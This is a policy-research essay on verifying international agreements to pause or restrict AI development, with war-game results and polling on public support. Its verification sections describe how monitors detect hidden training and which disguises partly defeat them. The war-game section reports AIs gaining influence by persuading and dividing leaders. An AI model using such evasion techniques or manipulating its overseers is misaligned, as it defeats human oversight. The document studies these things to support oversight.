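The United States began its atomic bomb project in 1941 because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The Manhattan Project, as it became known, was a national monopoly under military control. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everybody else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

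The war with Japan gave American leaders another reason to continue, and the Soviet Union soon gave them a third. Even so, the project's history is evidence against the idea that a nationalised AI project would slow down once it was safely ahead. The United States was four years ahead of its nearest rival and used the time to build more bombs. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling the technology before anyone had used it, but they did not. A government that wanted to use its lead for restricted AI would have to commit to this before it had the lead, because once it was ahead, the people running the project would have their own reasons to continue.

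CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows that governments can run a large scientific project together for decades. Twelve countries founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. CERN never asked its members to close their national laboratories or to stop anyone else from doing particle physics, so it doesn't need inspectors to search for secret accelerators. A laboratory on this model could build Scientist AI and split the cost of full-scale training among its members, but it would do nothing to restrain Birch.

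Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought takes as a model for an AGI project, began in 1964 with 11 countries. The American member, Comsat, started with about 61% of the investment and the votes. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. The United States accepted this loss of control because a global telephone network would be more valuable if more countries joined.

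Members that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid doing it serious economic harm. They could still launch satellites for their own domestic use, and the Soviet Union set up a rival organisation. Competing satellites took some of Intelsat's customers but didn't endanger its members. For a similar AI project to protect a restricted-first plan, governments would have to add a ban on outside development, which neither CERN nor Intelsat ever had to enforce.

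### What famous cases can show

These cases are famous because they worked unusually well, failed badly or changed history. Historians write less about weapons that no government thought worth building and agreements that quietly lapsed. We therefore can't infer much about the odds of an AI treaty by counting the successes among the famous cases. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation that one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how officials formed their beliefs and made their choices, and giving less weight to the outcome.

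Coe and Vaynman have somewhat better evidence for their claim, because the arms races they chose differ in period, weapons and type of government. Together these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. But all of them were between states that already saw each other as enemies, and relations between AI powers may be better or worse.

A historical case can show that something is possible, or how it went wrong. CERN shows that governments can share a costly laboratory, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a large country can hide a very large treaty violation.

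### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, so an agreement among them covered nearly everybody who could build a bomb. Private companies lead in AI, so each government would have to control its own companies before it could promise anything to another government. Private development could make inspection easier, at least at first. Coe and Vaynman expect inspectors to endanger a country less when they visit civilian firms that play no part in its security. That advantage would disappear as armies came to depend on the same data centres.

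AI also changes faster than nuclear technology did. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants thought they could base a system of control on uranium and thorium for the next ten or twenty years. A fixed limit on AI training, such as the one MIRI proposes, would be out of date much sooner unless governments also slowed research.

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) objects to the nuclear comparison because nuclear energy requires materials that only some countries have, and because bombs are expensive and hard to hide, whereas it predicts that AI weapons will be neither. Part of this objection does not apply to the most advanced chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws lessons from more than 50 years of international monitoring under over a dozen nuclear agreements. Baker focuses on AI development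 that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, where he thinks verification looks relatively tractable. He considers good verification necessary for an enforceable agreement, but only one consideration for governments deciding whether to seek one.

Controls on chips help less once a developer has trained a model. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could each watch the other destroy its missiles, but a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. If a thief copies a restricted AI, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. In none of the historical cases could someone make a forbidden weapon by copying a permitted one and retraining it.

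Finally, AI has large civilian benefits that people already rely on. In the 1940s the economic value of atomic energy was still uncertain, so governments were giving up something they had never had. Even so, Barnard and colleagues thought that no system of control could succeed unless it also developed the peaceful uses, partly because able scientists wouldn't work for an organisation that only forbade things. Restricted AI could serve the same purpose in an AI agreement by giving governments and companies something useful to build and sell while agents were prohibited, provided that it was good enough for them to accept the exchange.

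## What can be verified, and what cannot

An agreement that permits restricted AI and forbids agents works only if inspectors can tell which of the two a developer is building. This is much harder than finding a large data centre or detecting that its chips are being used for training.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into four questions. Did the developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Did its data centres do anything else? Does anyone have an undeclared data centre? Anyone who wants to cheat can choose the violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden data centres, a cheat would do better to build a hidden data centre, with a 60% chance of escaping detection.

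Baker and colleagues drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle answer all four questions.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of their own work | Some versions are on sale, but attackers could probably defeat them | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and owners may have to replace old chips |
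| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that passes between chips | Designs and early pilots | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work | Laboratory tests and simulations | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
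| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Ready | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on one another | In use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have all six layers, so that a cheat who got past one would still face the others. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

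### Where the chips are

A large data centre needs a big building, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could track new chips from the factory, require owners to register all the chips they have, and inspect a sample to check that nobody has moved them to an undeclared site. This would work less well for chips bought before registration began.

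*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how investigators might find hidden sites. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts. A power company would notice this demand but couldn't distinguish it from that of other industrial customers, and the owner could avoid the power company by generating electricity on site. Training produces distinctive traffic between chips, but that traffic stays inside the building. Power records are more useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. A 10-megawatt site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training, in little more than a day.

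Small clusters are much harder to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

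### How much computation, and whether it is training

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can calculate the most computation those chips could have performed from their number, speed and hours of operation. They then subtract the declared work to find how much capacity is unaccounted for. Power meters can help show how much of that capacity was used, because busy chips use more electricity than idle ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a formula for the maximum hidden computation consistent with a given record of power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that this limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can rerun the declared work.

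The remaining error could still be serious. If inspectors can't account for 10% of the computation in a data centre with 10,000 H100s, the missing computation could reach about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than 30 times MIRI's limit. To enforce such a low limit, inspectors therefore need to know whether the chips were training a model.

Training leaves a physical trace in the chips' power use, which changes as they repeatedly process data, work out how to change the model's parameters and update them. When a model is only answering questions, the chips do not update its parameters.

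In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a program that looks for this trace in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, it was right 98.2% of the time. They then devised 20 disguises and tested the program on each after training it on the others. Its accuracy averaged 92.2%, but fell to 43% on the hardest disguise. The method also depends on tamper-proof hardware, because a dishonest owner could otherwise send inspectors false readings.

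An inspector's own probe avoids that weakness. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and used a program to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. The methods they tried for disguising training slowed it by 28% to 69%. In the disguise that was hardest to detect, the owner trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and mixed this with ordinary question answering. The program caught 48% to 88% of these runs. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the parameters update raised this to at least 98%.

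Kimpson's monitor learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors don't have to predict how an owner will disguise training. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he hid among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds. But a dishonest owner could cause it to miss hidden training by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the declared work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely concealed one kind of hidden training.

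Both probe studies used a single chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips training together. This would catch a full-scale run but not a small one.

A meter on the whole data centre may suit large runs better. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of the eight disguises tested, only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was effective. The strongest version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day's observation still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale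 tests, training with the disguise took 93% to 267% more computation to get the same result. If that holds at full scale, a breakout on the same chips would take roughly two to four times as long, giving others more time to respond.

### What kind of training

Inspectors need to examine the training run to find out what a developer trained a model to do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed the basic method, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's parameters and the developer keeps a record of the training that produced it. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could collect enough untracked chips for a secret run.

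Later work turned this into a more detailed check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how inspectors can take one snapshot, repeat the recorded steps and see whether they arrive at the next snapshot. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks that different computers can check at the same time. The check has to tolerate small mismatches because rounding differs slightly between machines.

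Inspectors can't afford to repeat a whole frontier training run, so they would repeat a sample of it. If a developer divided its run into 1,000 blocks and falsified ten, inspectors who repeated 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of finding a false one. If the developer falsified only one, the chance would be 10%. A short final stage can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so inspectors should repeat all of that stage as well as a random sample of the rest. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

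Developers will also want to keep their methods secret. Harack and colleagues propose that each training run produce cryptographic commitments, short codes that don't reveal the data but can be used later to check that it hasn't been changed. The developer then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected and jointly guard. Software there checks the data against the codes, runs the inspectors' tests and releases only the results.

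Some verification is already possible. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which both sides could examine a program before it ran on their private data. The demonstration used confidential computing, a set of security features in recent AI chips that keeps data secret while a program uses it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but wouldn't rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

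The Oxford report classifies rules for computation in data centres as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. New chip features would take years to design and bring into wide use. Harack and colleagues think companies might be able to build and install separate devices, such as network taps, after as little as several months of focused work, but acknowledge many unanswered questions about cost and difficulty.

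Some of that work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo builds verification tools and hosted the chip in both probe studies, so it has an interest in their success. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both the failures and the successes.

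### How people use a finished model

A developer that has trained an approved model might secretly run a different one. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a way to prove which computation produced an answer. Creating the proof adds less than 1% to the computing time for an answer, and checking it takes about 0.1% of that time, so a developer could prove every answer. The proof doesn't show whether the use was legal, because it would be equally valid whether the approved model wrote a harmless poem or planned a cyber attack.

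Checking what people use a model for requires examining their questions and the model's answers. Scher suggests doing this with automatic filters, which many AI companies already run on their own systems. The companies could easily add forbidden AI research to what the filters look for, but they would find it hard to prove to an outside inspector that the filters check every exchange. Users could also disguise forbidden questions.

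Chips could instead run only models on an approved list. Scher compares this with the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which has a poor record. Neither approach affects a copy of the model running on undeclared chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### What researchers are working on

MIRI's draft would also restrict some AI research, and Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce such a rule. Some of them prevent violations rather than directly check for them.

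| Target | Measures | Highest priority | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | A small project has few people who could expose it |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI systems that review all code | Inspectors must know that every review happens and that nobody has fooled the reviewer |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code for new methods | Undeclared chips escape them |
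| The spread of dangerous AI and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can automate AI research | Nobody can reliably establish the most a model can do |

Scher ranked the measures informally and gave no cost or detection probability for any of them. Actual cost figures would be valuable because, in Gan's model, the cost of monitoring largely determines whether a pause is possible and how long it lasts. Scher describes whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees as straightforward to introduce. The signed statements would cost little but would be ineffective against a highly competent cheater. Most of the measures for declared chips need considerable research before they can be introduced.

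Many verification methods have precedents. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, although none has done so.

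Scher estimates that making the research illegal would cut the total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. He calls this figure speculative. It also has little bearing on a government that runs its own secret project.

Automation would weaken the measures that depend on people. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If AI replaces all but 20 of them, the chance falls to 18%. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, particularly if governments sign an agreement after AI has become good at AI research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers.

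### Why an oracle is hard to tell from an agent

If an agreement permits oracles, inspectors can't treat every large training run as a violation, so they have to judge each run's purpose. They also have to keep watching after training ends, because an owner can turn the finished oracle into an agent.

The easier way to turn an oracle into an agent is to add an ordinary program that acts on the oracle's answers and feeds the results back in. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and power meter readings would probably look the same as for any other question answering.

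The other way is further training, which takes little computation. An oracle with 90 billion parameters is about the largest that a developer could efficiently train under MIRI's draft without an exemption. Training it further on 100 million tokens of examples of agents at work would take 5.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 0.5% of what the draft allows without permission. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that owners could keep without declaring it, could finish in about an hour.

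Baker and colleagues designed their six layers to oversee thousands of chips working for several months, and warn that small-scale use may go undetected. They think chip security features and network taps might be able to track a single dangerous model. Chips would store its parameters encrypted, and only other chips with the same protection could decrypt them. Power meters couldn't track the model, because the power used by such a small job would fall within their margin of error.

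Testing the finished model doesn't solve the problem either. Inspectors can show that a model can act as an agent by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt may only mean that they didn't try the right method. A rule against models that could become agents would forbid Scientist AI. A workable rule would have to cover how Alder trains the oracle and how it uses the oracle afterwards.

### Inspecting a declared oracle

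Suppose an agreement lets Alder train one full-scale oracle in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would start with the training records, including the code, the data and the snapshots, which they could check in the neutral data centre without removing copies. Rerunning selected blocks of the training would show whether Alder had trained the model as it claimed. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the last snapshot matches the model that later answers questions. Otherwise, Alder could submit an honest oracle for inspection and then use another system.

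The reward signals are the most important part of those records. Bengio's design depends on never rewarding the system for the effects of its answers, so inspectors would look for code that lets the model take an action, observes the result and adjusts the parameters to make success more likely. They would also have to look for less obvious versions, such as Alder training the oracle to win high ratings from its users. That would reward the oracle for its effect on people, and it might learn to persuade them when it should inform them.

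Negotiators would have to settle some cases in the agreement. Developers often improve a model by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. This doesn't reward any action in the world, but much the same method can train an agent. Alder could also train an agent elsewhere and add a record of its behaviour to the oracle's training data. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit AI-generated training data, but says that methods for proving which data a developer used need further research.

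Next, inspectors would check the data centre's network connections. An oracle has to receive questions and return answers, but it doesn't need the internet, control of other computers or the ability to run its own code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes devices that fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips, without requiring either side to trust the other's processors. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to confirm that Alder's records of questions and answers were complete.

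A limit on outgoing data would also make theft harder. An oracle with 90 billion parameters takes up about 180 gigabytes. If 1,000 researchers each received 200 kilobytes of text a day, or more than 30,000 words, they would receive 0.2 gigabytes a day in total. A thief who secretly used the entire allowance would need about two and a half years to send out the model. Someone who could carry a storage device out of the building would need only a few minutes, so the site would also need physical guards and encrypted parameters.

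Finally, inspectors would need samples of the questions put to the AI and its answers. They would look for answers that reappear in a new question within seconds, which would suggest that software had replaced the person reading them. They would also look for long series of questions aimed at one practical goal, and for commands that a computer could carry out.

Slow cycles are harder to judge. Alder's researchers are supposed to ask the oracle for an experiment, run it and report the result. This is the same cycle that makes an agent, except that a person decides whether each experiment should go ahead. If researchers approve everything without thinking, the oracle is in effect directing the work. Alder could have researchers record why they approved or rejected each proposal. Inspectors could then check whether they ever rejected any, but no instrument can measure how carefully a person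 has thought.

Such an inspection could give other countries reasonable confidence about the declared oracle, but it couldn't rule out a stolen copy running on a few chips elsewhere.

### Which checks each route needs

Companies that promise one another not to build agents need the most detailed checks but have the least power to carry them out. Birch would have to let someone examine its training rewards and monitor how it used its models. Confidential computing may protect commercial secrets well enough for this, and outside evaluators working inside the companies could add some human judgement. But companies can't search one another's property for hidden chips, so they would depend on whistleblowers or a government. An agreed limit on computation would be easier to verify, but a low limit would also rule out a full-scale Scientist AI.

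A nationalised project can manage without foreign inspectors. Its government has to make sure that nobody at home is training a rival system, and it can use chip registers, cloud-computing records and search warrants. Abroad, it would rely on spies and export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that international cooperation might be unnecessary if the United States kept its lead through strong controls on chip exports and very strong protection of its models. But to convince rivals that it was building only an oracle, the project would have to accept the whole inspection described above.

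A pause between two states is easiest to verify if it stops all large-scale training. Both governments would still need to locate the chips, meter the data centres and search for secret sites. A pause that also covered research would need many of Scher's measures. If the pause exempted restricted AI, the two governments could confine that exemption to one jointly guarded data centre and treat any large-scale training elsewhere as a violation. Inspectors would then have to distinguish an oracle from an agent only at that site.

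An international monopoly works in much the same way, with the advantage that members have their own engineers inside the project. Harack and colleagues consider agreements to pool AI resources verifiable today, because shared institutions usually give members enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. Even if digital keys blocked unapproved training, members would still have to search for hidden chips outside the project and control how each member used the oracle's answers.

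Governments could therefore begin a general halt by relying on meters, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers while engineers finished the tools for inspecting an oracle. But Baker and colleagues point out that better chips and training methods make violations easier every year, and they doubt that any agreement could permanently keep a given level of AI out of reach. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against them.

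## War games, polls and expert surveys

Good inspection tools are useful only to governments that want an agreement. Researchers can't run a trial negotiation between real presidents, so they have watched other people play the presidents in war games. Pollsters have also asked Americans whether they would support slowing AI down.

### Games in which companies race

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game that a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players run the US and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the academics found that the companies in the game generally ended up racing. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own decisions.

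The developers drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements also emerged in these games, but players struggled to make them robust. If real companies behave the same way, Alder would learn little from a promise by Birch to hold back unless outsiders could see what Birch's managers were doing.

War game players may behave differently from executives. They lose nothing if the simulated world ends, which could make them reckless, but they also know the designers built the game to explore the dangers of AI, which could make them cautious. The designers also decide how much safety work slows a company down, so a game can show how people react to a given slowdown, but not how large the real one is.

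### Which country wants the pause

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, and one participant's account of two of them suggests that a pause depends heavily on which country wants it. In the first, the US administration was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried and competent government was China's, which considered both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

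The participant attributed the difference to bargaining power. If talks failed in the first game, the United States could still expect to win the race, at some risk of a takeover, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to support it against the United States. In the second game, even if China put all its resources into catching up in computing power and did better safety work than the Americans, it would still have nothing to offer a leader that didn't care about the risk.

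The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, perhaps by pressing early for a deal. Alder's restricted-first plan takes twelve months, so it would have finished too late in that game without a pause.

At one point in the game, non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If the world's stock of chips equalled 24 months of production, one month's output would add about 4% to it. After strikes destroyed three-quarters of the stock, a month's output would add about 17% to what remained. Destroying data centres would therefore give restricted-AI researchers much less time if the factories kept running and a rival could obtain the new chips.

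The AIs in the game gained influence partly through persuasion. Leaders needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used disagreements between people to advance their own goals. American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour. The participant wasn't sure real AIs would be so persuasive. If they were, an honest oracle with no goals could be valuable to negotiators long before it helped anyone solve alignment.

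Two games can't establish that American leadership made the difference. The players may have been more skilful in one of them, or the AI may have drawn more dangerous goals.

### Crises in the White House

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest set of exercises. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. Rich Girven, writing about an earlier stage, counted 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player-hours. Each run lasted two hours, so the average game had about 13 players. Players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

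*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario called Two Moonshots. China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks Washington for immediate support. Girven wrote that several needs came up across the six runs, including credible technical verification and the ability to act quickly. Verification would matter here even without a treaty, because officials who can't check the company's claim don't know whether the United States is ahead.

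RAND's players act as members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. RAND used the same format for four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. Because all the players advise one president, these games can show what American officials would want before negotiating, but not whether two governments would reach a deal.

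None of these published results comes from an experiment that randomly varied the rules, for instance by letting inspectors into a rival's data centres in half the games. If players agreed to a pause 30% of the time without inspections and 60% of the time with them, researchers would need roughly 40 games under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND has already run more games than that, but the games in such an experiment would all have to use the same scenario and have players on both sides of the negotiation.

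### What Americans say about the pace of AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, by The Economist/YouGov, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac University, CBS News/YouGov and Fox News.

| Poll | Sample | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety | 77% | Not published | Not published |
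| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI technology in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down AI research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |

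Only Quinnipiac and CBS asked what companies should do, and their results differ by 22 points. Sampling error would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points between two polls of this size. In both of its cautious options, Quinnipiac gave a reason and an end point by specifying that the restraint would last until the systems' safety could be evaluated. CBS asked only about speed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% wanted companies to stop altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's. News in the week between the polls may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably matters too, which suggests that a pause with a stated purpose would be more popular than an open-ended one.

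Polls on extinction need the same care. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Politico's 63% included 26% who called the risk only moderate, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The other 37% thought the risk was significant or that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which is close to the ABC result.

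### What happens when China enters the question

Support falls when slowing down might mean losing a lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of its poll, which described respondents as split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. The Blaze reported that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Among respondents on the left, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% on the right.

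In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a majority of respondents wanted American companies to slow down or stop, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views seem to conflict, but an agreement that slowed both countries could satisfy people who held both, because the United States would keep its lead. The published totals guarantee only that about 5% of respondents held both views, which is the minimum overlap between 55% and a bare majority. The real overlap may be much larger, but none of these polls asked directly about an agreement with China.

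*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said it was highly important to compete with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But respondents rated each goal separately, so those who called both very important didn't have to say which they would give up if a pause meant choosing between them.

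Earlier polls for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that campaigns for more cautious development, did make respondents choose. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported on a 2024 survey of 1,040 people. In it, 50% wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and strict testing, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

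That result supports a treaty less strongly than it appears to. Under the option, the United States was ahead and could stop everyone else, and there was no mention of Chinese inspectors in American data centres. In practice, such a plan might require sanctions or sabotage. The question also offered no middle course, such as regulating American companies while continuing to compete.

AIPI had asked about superintelligence a year earlier. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of 1,118 respondents wanted regulation to actively prevent it. YouGov also worded the argument that America should reach superintelligence before China in five ways, and most respondents rejected it each time. The Politico result three years later was much closer, but the questions, the sponsors and the state of AI had all changed, so we can't conclude from the two polls that opinion moved.

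These surveys covered only Americans. Even if support in the United States were overwhelming, negotiators could not infer from it what Chinese citizens want, or how much those wishes would affect their government.

### Whether support would survive the cost

People can support a pause in a poll without giving up anything, but a real pause might leave them with less capable AI at work, slower medical research or lower pension returns. To measure willingness to pay, a pollster could ask different groups whether they would accept a pause that cost their household, say, $100, $500 or $2,000 a year. Of the questions in these polls, those about falling behind China come closest to testing such a trade-off, and respondents were divided when Politico asked one.

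An agreement could include a limit on data centres, which would slow the shrinking of Gan's response window and might attract people with little interest in AI safety. About two-thirds of respondents in the ABC poll opposed building new data centres in the United States, and more opposed them in their own communities. But an American limit alone would let China catch up in computing power, so the United States would have to time its limit to match China's.

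### Expert odds and what they would change

Experts might know better than the public whether an agreement is likely, but no published survey seems to have asked a broad group of them for the probability of a US–China pause, a nationalised project or a voluntary halt by companies. *AI 2040* puts the chance of its verified slowdown at 3–15%, but that estimate comes from five people who all worked on the scenario.

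Alder needs to estimate the chance of a pause to decide how to prepare. Suppose its restricted-first plan has a 60% chance of success if competitors pause and a 20% chance if they don't. If the chance of a pause is 10%, the plan's overall chance of success is 24%. Alder will then probably face a race, so it has more reason to spend its money on making restricted AI faster to build. If the chance of a pause is 50%, the plan's overall chance of success rises to 40%, and Alder has more reason to work on an exemption that would let it continue during the pause.

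A useful survey would ask for separate odds of an agreement before and after a serious AI accident, because one reached only after the accident might be too late for Alder. It should also ask how long the agreement would last, since a 30% chance of a six-month pause is of little use to a developer who needs two years.

### The question about restricted AI

None of these games or polls specifically addressed restricted AI. Respondents who wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI might have meant every new model, or only agents that could act without permission.

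Some of their answers suggest that an exemption for restricted AI could be popular. Restricted AI fits the wish to keep AI under human control, and CBS found that many people who wanted to slow down also hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs, which are among the uses Bengio proposes. The most common fear in the ABC poll was that AI would hack secure computer systems, which 73% saw as a high risk and which a confined oracle couldn't do by itself. Restricted AI would do less for the 62% who saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, because people could come to depend on an oracle as easily as on an agent.

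A pollster could cheaply test whether exempting systems that only answer questions changes support for a pause on new AI. The pollster would ask half of a sample of 2,000 people about a pause on all new AI and the other half about a pause with the exemption. A difference in support of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The second group should also hear that an owner could turn an exempt system into an agent, because opponents of the exemption would bring that up.

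## What developers have promised and done

A company can slow down without waiting for voters or a treaty. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, for weeks at a time, and both then asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. Conditional commitments are meant to keep a developer from falling behind its rivals, because it stops only if they do.

### Promises made before 2026

OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the earlier example, the same promise from Birch would give Alder all the time it needed. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was. The charter also has no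 rule for which company should stop if two each have a better-than-even chance.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer stopped. Two months later, OpenAI's leaders suggested that companies could coordinate through a government-led project or a joint agreement to limit the growth of AI capabilities. They also warned that halting superintelligence would require global surveillance and might still fail, according to *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

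*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out a fuller scheme in four versions. Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work. They would then study the danger and resume only when they met agreed safety thresholds.

| Version | Why developers pause | Likely weak point |
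|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Joint agreement | They have promised one another | Competition law may forbid the agreement |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and all pause if any model fails | Members must trust the auditor with their secrets |
| Legal duty | The law requires tests and pauses | It doesn't bind foreign developers |

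Whether Alder could keep working during such a pause would depend on what counts as related research. An oracle that gave good answers about weapons could fail a test and trigger the pause.

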